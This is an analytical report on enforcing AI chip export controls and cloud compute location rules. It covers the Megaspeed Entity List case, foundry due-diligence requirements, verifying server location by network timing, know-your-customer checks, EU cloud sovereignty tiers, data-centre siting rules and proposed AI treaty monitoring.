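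On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies and organisations. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to American export law, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion, but did not find that they had diverted anything.

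Megaspeed had stated a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). American authorities had been investigating it since 2024. Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the listing had taken so long, which is a fair question because the standard of proof is low and BIS did not need to establish where any chip had gone. BIS may have wanted to avoid alerting suspects during a criminal investigation. But the listing came two weeks after reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, and after the Treasury secretary complained publicly that Commerce had not acted. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry.

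Larger claims have since circulated. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions suspicions that the executive helped divert $7.5 billion worth of chips, and cites unnamed sources who claim that 1.5 million GPUs were smuggled. The two figures can't describe the same chips, since that would make each GPU worth $5,000, and Megaspeed paid about $34,000 for each of its own. The 1.5 million figure also exceeds the top of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025, which is about 1.1 million chips. Neither claim comes with a method that anyone could check.

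The listing also has a practical weakness. BIS listed seven companies by name and gave "7Road International" as an alias for two of them. A supplier can screen for those names, but it has to investigate ownership to recognise a new company that the same people set up later.

### What "made in" means for a chip

An investigator tracing a chip back to where it was made first has to ask which country the law treats as its origin, and that depends on which law applies. Customs officers need an origin to know which tariff to charge. When goods were made in several countries, officers usually choose the one where the last decisive step happened, but American and Chinese practice differ on which step that is.

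The United States assigns origin to the country where a product last underwent a "substantial transformation" into a different article. American customs officials have generally treated packaging as that step for chips, because it turns a bare die into a working component. In April 2025, during the US-China tariff dispute, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the place where a chip's wafer was fabricated as its origin, regardless of where the chip was packaged. It cited Chinese customs rules that base origin on a change in the product's tariff category.

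| Chip | Origin in American practice | Origin in Chinese practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated in Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia | Malaysia | Taiwan |
| Fabricated in the United States, packaged in Taiwan | Taiwan | United States |

The Chinese approach let importers bring in American-designed chips from Taiwanese factories without paying China's tariffs on American goods. China's customs service could still rule differently on a particular product, as American officials can.

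Neither answer determines whether American export controls apply. Those cover goods made in the United States, wherever they are now, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% of the value. They also cover some foreign goods that contain no American parts at all, under the foreign direct product rule. It has two main tests for an advanced chip made abroad:

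- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- A factory made it, and the factory itself, or a major part of it, is the direct product of such technology or software.

An H100 from Taiwan can meet the first test because of how Nvidia designed it, and the second because of the machines TSMC used to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it extremely difficult to make a chip above its performance limits without American technology, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. The Bureau therefore claims authority even when one Polish company sells another a server that has never been in the United States.

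The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which added more direct product rules to limit the ability of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide version for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, under the new remote-access provision a company can't avoid the controls by building American chips into a larger foreign machine so that they fall below the 25% share.

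### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

The foreign direct product rule stopped TSMC from working openly for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and applied a direct product rule to it in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die from TSMC. According to news reports, TechInsights told TSMC, which told the American government. TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a chip matching the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List.

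A lab can trace a chip to its foundry without the owner's cooperation. Each foundry's process leaves differences in the size and arrangement of a chip's tiny structures, and replacing a label doesn't change them. These differences identify only the foundry, so TSMC had to compare the die with its customers' designs to find out who had ordered it. The lab also has to obtain a processor first, and examining one doesn't reveal how many others exist.

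CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies, but does not explain the source of that number. If it is right, this route could matter as much as smuggling. Analysts usually estimate that Huawei's 910B runs at about a third of an H100's speed, so 2 million of them would provide roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggled chips. That comparison assumes one die per processor and that Huawei had enough memory and packaging capacity to finish them all, which is far from certain.

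### What foundries have to check

A foundry can be deceived because it may not know how fast the chips it makes will be. BIS's January 2025 rule describes several reasons for this. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file may not make the final performance clear. The customer can also hire a separate packager to combine several modest dies into one fast chip.

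BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and a fast type of memory that AI chips use. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, and BIS later concluded that chips below that threshold could also exceed its performance limits.

The 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that a foundry can check without trusting its customer. BIS presumes that any logic chip from a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or better is a controlled AI chip. (The numbers are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and 16-nanometre chips are about ten years old.) A foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in three main ways:

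- The designer was on a list that BIS had approved, which began with 33 companies, or had "authorized" status.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and vouched that the whole package had few enough transistors, generally under 30 billion.
- A packager on another approved list, with 24 companies at first, vouched for the same thing.

Counting the whole package keeps companies from getting around the limit by combining dies. "Authorized" designers are based in Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate on export controls, and have no parent company in a restricted country. They answer questions about their ownership and business, and each quarter the foundry reports the answers to BIS, along with the products and quantities it sold them. BIS assigned this work to the foundries because only a few can make such chips, while they have many customers.

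In November 2026 BIS removed the second and third ways for many designers. According to National Law Review, the change applies to designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries that BIS considers high-risk. Three companies that each design a small 14-nanometre television chip now face different treatment, even if their chips are identical.

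| Designer's home and parent company | Until November 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The transistor count is enough | The transistor count is enough |
| Malaysia | The transistor count is enough | The designer needs BIS approval, or the foundry needs a licence |
| China | The transistor count is enough | The foundry needs a licence, because Chinese designers can't get approval |

BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign foundries to make the AI chips they cannot buy, and under its restrictions a company like Sophgo could no longer rely on a favourable transistor count. The restrictions also hold up ordinary products. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it reviewed them, and an unnamed source expected delays for smartphone and self-driving chips. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers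 of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized, so any that BIS has not already approved will face immediate disruption.

Front companies can adapt by moving to another country. A Chinese group that secretly controlled a designer in Germany could still have small chips made based on their transistor count. For larger chips, it would have to apply to BIS and lie about its owners, which gives investigators documents to check and prosecutors a false statement to charge. The foundry's quarterly reports could also expose a small designer that ordered far more chips than its known customers could use. None of these checks tracks the chips after the foundry or packager delivers them. A designer that passed the checks honestly could still sell its stock to Huawei a year later, and BIS might not find out until somebody took apart another processor.

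## Finding out where a cloud service runs and who uses it

A company that rents computing power usually doesn't see the chip, the rack or the shipping papers. It sends data to an internet address and gets results back. If its contract promises that the work will stay in Germany, it needs a way to check. A regulator looking at the same service needs to know who rents the machines, because section 744.24 of the American rules depends on it.

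### Regions and overflow

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, which usually cover one metropolitan area and have names such as "Frankfurt". A customer who rents a whole server chooses its region. But many customers of AI models don't rent a server and instead send each request to a gateway, a computer that passes it to whichever GPUs are free. If every GPU in Frankfurt is busy, the provider can make the customer wait, refuse the request or send it to another region.

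In 2025 customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could let their requests move among a group of regions, such as those in the European Union, or go anywhere in the world. Microsoft's Azure offered a similar choice. Its global setting kept stored data in the area the customer had chosen but let Microsoft process prompts wherever it ran the model.

For a hospital in Munich that stores its records in Frankfurt, the choice works like this:

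| Setting | When Frankfurt is full | Promise the provider can still keep |
|---|---|---|
| One region | The request waits or fails | Stored and processed in Germany |
| European regions | The request may go to Stockholm or Paris | Stored in Germany, processed in the EU |
| All regions | The request may go to Virginia | Stored in Germany |

A provider could truthfully advertise "data stored in Germany" in all three rows, so the hospital has to ask where the GPUs that process its prompts are, and whether logs, backups and support staff are in the same country.

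### What a residency promise proves

A data-residency promise commits the provider to store or process data in a named place. Amazon says its European Sovereign Cloud stores customers' data only in Europe and keeps it separate from Amazon's other regions, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. Microsoft and Google make similar promises.

A contract with such a clause lets the hospital sue over a breach but doesn't help it detect one. An audit of the routing settings and a sample of logs is better evidence, but it covers only the services and months examined. If the provider switched on overflow routing in June, the report from a March audit would still be accurate, but the hospital's data might be in Virginia. A certificate usually gives less detail, since it states that the provider's procedures met a standard. All three are more useful against an honest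 provider's mistakes than against a provider that lies, because the provider supplies most of the records.

Even if the provider keeps its promise about location, the CLOUD Act lets US law enforcement demand data that American companies hold, wherever they store it. *Cloud* (digital-magazin.de, 2026) reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for the German interior ministry reached the same conclusion about data centres in the EU. The hospital could protect its stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, but a model ordinarily has to process prompts unencrypted. So the hospital also needs to know who controls the company that runs the GPUs.

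### Timing a server

Researchers have tried to verify server locations by measurement instead of relying on the provider's claim. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a system that lets a web browser check where a website's server is. It looks up the server's claimed location in a database of internet addresses and picks three trusted computers, called verifiers, that surround that location. Each verifier times its connection to the server and to the other two verifiers, repeating each measurement and keeping the shortest time. The system subtracts 5 milliseconds from each time to the server to allow for delays near the ends of the connection.

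The test uses a fact about right-angled triangles. If two verifiers stand at opposite ends of a circle's diameter, any point on the circle forms a right angle with them, so the squares of its distances to the two verifiers add up to the square of the diameter. For a point inside the circle, the sum is smaller. The system treats times as distances and accepts the claimed location if

*a*² + *b*² ≤ *c*²

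where *a* and *b* are the times from the server to the two verifiers and *c* is the average time between the verifiers. Suppose *c* is 20 ms. Times of 12 and 14 ms pass, because 144 + 196 = 340, which is less than 400. Times of 12 and 18 ms add up to 468 and fail. The server needs to pass for only one of the three pairs, and if it fails them all, the system tries other triangles. A server that delays its replies only makes *a* and *b* larger, so it can't pass that way. A slow connection between the verifiers is more dangerous, because it raises *c* and makes the circle too big.

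The researchers tested the system with 20 verifiers in North America. They started with 94 university websites, assuming that universities host them on campus, and removed 11 that turned out to use a cloud or a content delivery network (a set of servers that keep copies of a site in many places). The system accepted 81 of the remaining 83 true claims. Both failures involved the same extremely slow verifier. The system also rejected all 100 false claims, which were for servers in Europe, East Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

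The system made no errors in 100 tries on false claims, but its true error rate on them could still be about 3%. The servers were also on other continents or far to the south, so the test doesn't show whether the system could tell Germany from Poland. The researchers attribute the perfect score to limited preliminary testing.

Sellers of proxy servers, which pass on customers' traffic so that it seems to come from another country, did much worse in a later test. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Zachary Weinberg, Shinyoung Cho and colleagues used network delays to check the locations of 2,269 proxy servers from seven companies. About a third were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable. Databases that match internet addresses to locations tended to agree with the sellers, so a method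 that trusts such a database can repeat false claims. The 2016 system uses a database only to find the claimed location, which it then tests.

Some of the same researchers later worked on choosing fewer and better landmarks, and in 2026 Alpay and Alpay placed the host of a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. Timing a cloud server has therefore become more practical, but these methods all measure the machine that answers on the network. The 2016 system, for example, checks only the first machine the browser connects to.

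For an AI service, the machine that answers a timing test is probably the gateway. A gateway in Frankfurt could pass a hospital's prompt to GPUs in Virginia, about 6,500 km away, and still pass every timing test. The detour adds at least 65 ms at the speed of light in fibre, but a large model often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, and that time varies with the length of the prompt and the queue, so the hospital couldn't reliably detect the detour from the delay. It would need a timed exchange with the GPU itself, like the one researchers have proposed for exported chips, and the provider would have to allow it.

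### Tagging a server

In the 2010s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a different approach in a proof of concept called trusted geolocation. The cloud operator writes a location tag into a tamper-resistant security chip on each server. When the server starts, it reports the tag along with measurements of its firmware and basic software. The software that manages the cloud compares these with approved values and places a customer's job only on a server that passes and has the right tag. If the operator tries to move the job to another server, the software checks that one too.

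This solves the overflow problem better than timing from outside, because the check happens before the job moves and covers the machine that does the work. But the tag is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. If someone tags a server "Germany" and then ships it to another country, the security chip will still report "Germany". The approach therefore suits a provider that wants to prevent its own mistakes, or an auditor who can visit the servers and check the tags. A customer who suspects the provider of lying would also want a timing check, since a distant server can't fake a fast reply.

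### A chip that passes every location check

None of these methods identifies the user. Suppose a Singapore company lawfully installs 1,600 H100s in Johor and rents them all to an Australian reseller. The reseller rents 900 of them to a software company registered in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai. Those 900 chips total about 14.2 million TPP, more than section 744.24 allows without a licence.

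| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| A landmark in Singapore times the chips | Pass, because they are in Johor |
| An inspector reads the serial numbers | Pass |
| The operator screens the reseller | Pass, because its owners are Australian |
| The operator asks who the reseller's customers are | Finds the software company, if the reseller names it |
| Someone traces the software company's owners | Finds the Shanghai parent |

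The first three checks cost the most to set up and find nothing. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the relevant questions, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is providing it to a restricted company.

According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers. In this example the data centre's only customer is the Australian reseller, so a supplier could collect a complete and truthful file on the reseller and never learn of the software company. The licence requirement still covers access "to or for" a restricted company, so a careful operator would make the reseller disclose its tenants rather than rely on the reseller's own clean record.

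The rule also requires a licence if the reseller trains a model for the Shanghai company without giving it access to the GPUs (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Connection logs would then show only Australians, so an investigator would have to find the contract or the payment.

### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check is a seller's inquiry into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Banks have long made such checks. Chip exporters make them too, but Avellar and Grunewald report that most of these consist of collecting general company information. They propose a more thorough version for high-risk sales, which a compliance team or an outside auditor could carry out:

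1. Collect the buyer's registration number, its chain of owners with their percentages, the names of its directors, the address of its computing facilities and its intended use.
2. Compare the names with the American government's lists of restricted and sanctioned parties. These include the Entity List and the lists of military users and of people who have lost their export privileges.
3. Use a commercial platform that combines company records from many countries to look for hidden links.
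4. Sign a statement that the checks took place and that someone resolved any warning signs, and send it to BIS.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as medium in effectiveness. A platform can find only what is in its data, so a sophisticated buyer could avoid detection by operating through a country with poor company records. They also see the checks as a way to screen buyers before a sale, with little use for monitoring afterwards. A cloud operator is better placed to monitor than a chip seller, which can only refuse the next order. The operator deals with its tenants every month, so it can repeat the check and cut off any tenant that fails.

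An operator or exporter may prefer not to look closely at a good customer. The researchers therefore want accredited auditors to confirm that companies made the checks and did not deliberately avoid learning about their customers, for example by telling sales staff to discourage talk about end uses. BIS would set a trigger, such as a number of chips bought within a year, and its software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers with no file. An exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had reached the trigger, but it would also have to keep the shipments out of BIS's other records.

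American rules already contain parts of this. The January 2026 policy on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access, so a Chinese company that lawfully buys the chips must check its own users. The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). The proposal covered anyone who rented infrastructure from them, including in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply. But it required only an identity check, which a shell company with genuine registration papers could pass.

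Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This limit roughly matches BIS's older test, which applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre, but it doesn't satisfy the new one. Under Nvidia's limit, the operator of a hall with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24.

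### Owners who change

A company's ownership is harder to establish than its name, and a few percentage points can determine whether restrictions apply. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions on companies on certain American lists to any business at least half owned by them. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that the rule counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed owners. The rule therefore covered a data-centre tenant owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, but would no longer have covered it if the second had sold one percentage point to an unlisted buyer.

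Under the rule, an exporter that could not work out who owned its customer had to find out or apply for a licence. Foley Hoag concludes that nobody could comply without tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so exporters have to check the rule's current status.

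The Affiliates Rule would help with a listed company's subsidiaries but much less with its sister companies. If the people behind Megaspeed personally owned a new cloud company, Megaspeed would own none of it. The November rule depends on control as well as shares, which makes it broader and harder to apply. National Law Review notes that BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping it "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

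Ownership records also go out of date. A tenant can pass every check in January and have a Chinese parent company by March. An operator could require tenants to report changes of ownership and could search company registers every month, but registers in different countries record different things, often late. Honest tenants will report a sale, but a dishonest one can use a nominee, who holds shares on another person's behalf, and the register may never show a change.

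### Does the business need this much computing?

An auditor can also compare the work a customer says it will do with its company filings, annual reports and financial statements, to see whether the work fits the business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing. In the Johor case, an auditor might ask why a software company with a dozen employees and no published product needs 900 H100s.

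The two researchers rate this check low because a restricted company can buy or create a front company whose business would explain its computing use. They suggest it mainly for countries with a low risk of diversion. They also warn that weapons research may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so a check that applies only above a high threshold could miss the worst uses.

The size of the building is an even weaker clue. National Law Review notes that BIS's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look out for data centres above 10 megawatts. The 758 H100s that exceed the November threshold draw only about half a megawatt at full power, excluding cooling and other equipment. They could take up a small part of a site that is itself below 10 megawatts.

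### Auditing capacity

A cloud operator knows how many GPUs it has assigned to each customer, because it has to send out bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report these figures to BIS or an auditor twice a year, calculated as follows:

Total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer that ran 700 H100s for 30 days at 40% of peak speed would have used about 7 × 10^23 operations. This assumes that an H100 peaks at 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If the provider cannot measure what percentage of peak speed the chips reached, it can assume a typical figure or estimate one from their electricity use.

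That total is useful for judging training runs, but section 744.24 limits the computing power available at one time. An auditor checking the November rule therefore needs logs showing which machines each customer could use at each moment. Invoices are enough only if they list the number of GPUs and the dates.

The provider can also compare the sum of every customer's hours with the total hours it billed. Both figures could leave out a customer the provider has concealed entirely, so an auditor should also compare them with the number of GPUs in the building and the power they draw. Suppose a provider with 2,000 GPUs reports that customers used 1,100, but the other 900, supposedly idle, draw close to full power month after month. The provider might be running its own models on them, in which case it should be able to show evidence of that work.

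Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium and note that nobody yet uses them to check export controls. In the Johor example, the operator's logs would show one customer, the Australian reseller, with 1,600 GPUs. Only the reseller's logs would show the 900. The audit duty would therefore have to cover every company that sublets the GPUs, and some of those companies may be in countries where BIS cannot compel an answer.

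Capacity audits have the same gap as section 744.24, since a restricted company can split its orders among several operators. The researchers suggest that providers share information on a common platform, as banks do to spot fraud across institutions. Sharing customer names would expose a company that used the same name everywhere. If the company used a different shell company for each provider, someone would first have to find out that the shells had the same owner, so the platform would depend on the ownership checks it was meant to support.

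### What customers would have to reveal

Capacity audits are less intrusive than checking what the GPUs are computing, because counting GPU-hours doesn't require reading a customer's prompts or opening its models. But the logs are still sensitive, since a competitor could use them to learn when a company began a large training run and how big it was. An information-sharing platform would reveal these details to rival cloud companies unless it disclosed only matches above a threshold.

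Confidentiality also limits what operators can hand over now. Malaysian operators, for example, have mostly promised it to their clients. New contracts can include a right to disclose, but existing customers would have to agree to add one, and an honest customer may refuse because it doesn't want an American agency to hold a list of its owners and facilities.

### Europe's combined test

The European Union wants to know whether a foreign government or company could read its data or switch off its services, so it looks at who owns the provider, whereas BIS in the United States looks at who owns the user. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* assesses location, ownership and the origin of hardware together. The Commission first presented it in October 2025 for a purchase of cloud services. In April 2026 it awarded a €180 million contract to four providers (European Commission,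 *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026), and it has since published guidance for other public bodies.

| Part of the test | What evaluators consider |
|---|---|
| Location | Whether storage and processing stay in Europe, with no fallback to other countries |
| Ownership and law | Where the final decisions are made, how likely a foreign takeover is, and which non-EU laws could force access |
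| Origin | Where companies made or assembled the hardware, and who controls its firmware |

The words "no fallback" exclude the kind of overflow routing that would send the Munich hospital's prompts to Virginia.

Evaluators group their questions under eight objectives, including these three subjects as well as security, day-to-day operations and environmental sustainability. Each answer earns points and a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), from 0 for no sovereignty to 4 for full sovereignty. A provider's overall level is its lowest level in any objective. Evaluators use the points only to compare providers that reach the minimum level, which was SEAL-2 in the 2026 purchase.

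The two calculations can give very different results. dri.es reproduces the weights from October 2025, which gave 20% to the supply chain and 10% to legal matters. A provider with full marks everywhere except half marks on legal matters would score 95 out of 100, but it would still be excluded if its legal answers reached only SEAL-1. Taking the lowest level prevents a provider from making up for American ownership with strong results in an unrelated area such as recycling.

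The Commission admits two weaknesses. No provider can realistically reach SEAL-4 today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware, so the Commission suggests relaxing that level at least temporarily. The assessment also begins with the bidders' own declarations, which took evaluators a lot of work to check. They looked beyond the bidder to its subcontractors and suppliers, and asked 19 of the 43 questions (the Commission's news article counts 48 criteria) again for every technical layer, such as storage and networking. This is a thorough way to find a foreign dependency that the bidder discloses or that appears in public records. The guidance describes no independent measurement, such as a timing check, to test a location claim.

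### The proposed European law

The Commission wants to extend a similar approach to public bodies across the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, partly because the EU depends on foreign cloud and AI providers. Each public body would assess the risks of a service and then buy it at one of four levels. The digital-magazin.de article and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* give the requirements and the shares the Commission expects.

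| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public data or services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and processing in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | Independence from non-EU countries, which could not switch the service off | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, without foreign interference | 1% |

Level 1 is mostly about location. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, the big American cloud companies will probably meet it in their European regions, although they would also have to guarantee that they are not required to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government. At level 2, staff and equipment must be in the EU too. From level 3 up, an American company's ownership matters much more than its location, though the Commission could recognise providers from some other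 countries.

Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for a study that puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. ITPro reports that the study attributes 69% of the law's impact to redesigning software, and that up to €80 billion would come from effects on private companies. The trade body has an interest in a high figure, and much of the total depends on whether the Commission later uses its power to extend the rules to sectors such as banking. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues instead that the law will probably preserve the status quo. Because 70% of public data is at level 1, most public contracts would stay open to the current American suppliers.

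The two members of the European Parliament responsible for the bill presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) says they fear "sovereignty washing" and companies shopping for the easiest label, and want accredited auditors to apply the same standards in every member state. This would address the Commission's difficulty with self-declarations if the auditors checked routing logs and ownership records as well as the answers. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* adds that the draft would require private companies in critical sectors to assess which of their activities need a higher level. They could keep those activities separate from the rest of their computing, and an auditor would then have to check the separation inside a shared data centre. Parliament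 and the member states still have to negotiate, and Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption.

European and American rules may also conflict. To reach SEAL-3 on legal matters, a provider needs "complete insulation" from non-EU legislation. Section 744.24 applies to American AI chips in Frankfurt just as it does in Johor, so on a strict reading no provider that uses them could reach that level. A French operator that wants more Nvidia GPUs has to give its supplier enough information about its customers to satisfy BIS. If it refuses in order to protect those customers from American authorities, the supplier has to presume that the chips are for a restricted use and may need a licence to deliver them.

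## Siting restrictions and buffer zones

A government can also restrict where data centres are built, by barring them from certain neighbourhoods, land around military bases or areas near a border. Such a rule can apply to everyone who builds there, so officials often don't need to trace ownership to enforce it. It works best against harms that depend on the building's location, such as noise, and much less well against harms from the computing, which people can use from anywhere with a network connection.

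### Setbacks and moratoria

In September 2024, Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted a typical local rule that requires new data-centre buildings to be at least 200 feet (61 m) from residential property and at least a mile from the entrance to a Metro station. A county official can check these distances on the site plan before construction begins. Signal timing would be useless at this scale, because light travels 61 metres and back in 0.4 microseconds.

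A moratorium is even simpler to enforce, because the city stops issuing permits. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after residents objected to a proposed data-centre campus. But both kinds of rule control construction, so enforcing them provides little evidence of where AI compute ends up. The owner of an existing data centre could replace old servers with H100s without applying to construct a new building, as long as the site had enough power and cooling.

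Developers can also avoid these rules. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for new data centres but exempted sites that generate their own power. A developer planning a 100-megawatt site could wait, move to Oklahoma, or stay in Texas and build a gas plant next door. The third choice is a success if the aim was to protect the grid, but not if it was to have fewer data centres, and it may expose residents to noise and fumes from the turbines. Nobody can yet tell which choice most developers made, since large sites take years to build.

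Developers can respond to siting restrictions by building just outside the restricted area. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed on a limited scale in 2022. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, a few kilometres away in Malaysia, though cheap land and power would have drawn some of them there anyway. Developers can also split a site across a boundary. According to TechSpot, Elon Musk's company xAI put the gas turbines for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, over the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

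Self-powered sites are harder to verify in one way, because no utility has a record of their electricity use. But they also leave new evidence, such as gas pipelines, air-pollution permits and rows of turbines visible in satellite images.

### Foreign owners near military bases

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. Under 31 CFR Part 802, it can also review foreign purchases and leases of land near ports and more than 200 listed military installations. The main distances are one mile from any listed installation and 100 miles from the more sensitive ones. The committee can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it, but the rule doesn't ban foreign owners from these zones.

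In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne had bought the land in 2022 and installed cryptocurrency-mining machines there, which it also had to remove. The company had not notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which learned of the purchase from a member of the public. Notifying the committee of a land deal is voluntary, so officials had to find the site before they could measure its distance from the base on a map.

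The list of military sites can also leave out sensitive ones. In 2022 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States decided that it had no authority over a Chinese company's plan for a corn mill about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, because the base was not on the list. The Treasury Department added the base the next year.

These rules don't cover remote use. Part 802 applies to people who gain rights over land, such as the right to enter it or keep others out, and a Chinese company that rents time on an American firm's servers next to the same base gains no such rights. That makes sense if the concern is antennas or cameras within sight of the missiles, but it would be a serious gap if the concern were the computing itself.

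### Proposals for AI treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recommend building large AI data centres in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. They expect rival states to use threats of sabotage against AI projects to deter one another from racing for dominance in AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres in remote areas but doesn't give a minimum distance from cities, which a rule would need before anyone could check compliance. Such a rule could also conflict with Part 802, the US regulations on foreign property deals near military sites, because some of the emptiest parts of the United States surround missile fields. Remote sites would be easier to watch, since a building that uses 100 megawatts is more conspicuous on a plain than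 in an industrial suburb. That suits the paper's deterrence strategy, because a state can only threaten a data centre that it can find.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extreme danger, has drafted a treaty that would gather AI chips in monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals and finds that only this one would consolidate chips this way. The treaty would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and if inspectors couldn't establish what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

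Consolidation would simplify an inspector's job. Under most rules, an inspector who finds 500 H100s in a basement still has to work out who owns them and what they are computing, but under the draft treaty their presence there would already be a violation. Inspectors would still have to find the basement, and how hard that is depends on how small a cluster the treaty covers. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in three of the proposals. The table converts the limits on computing speed into H100s, at 10^15 operations per second each.

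| Proposal | Clusters to monitor or license | Clusters to prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's draft treaty | More than 16 H100s | No limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The draft treaty instead prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. About 320 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach that limit in three months. They would use less than half a megawatt, about as much as a large supermarket.

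Location also affects whether a country would let inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because few states would open those to foreigners.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

Finding an undeclared site is harder than checking a declared one, because someone has to search every building that could hold it instead of comparing one set of coordinates with a map. The easiest first step is to search documents. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people spent most of a summer going through investor presentations, county websites and local news reports of zoning applications. Public officials have used a similar approach to find unpermitted buildings. Handan-Nader, Ho and Liu (2020) report that Montana regulators looked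 for zoning violations on Google Earth, and that Massachusetts regulators compared satellite images with permit records by hand.

Satellite images, permits and company statements can reveal data centres whose developers have nothing to hide. Epoch AI has combined these sources to catalogue sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It concentrates on the largest sites, but told 404 Media that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute.

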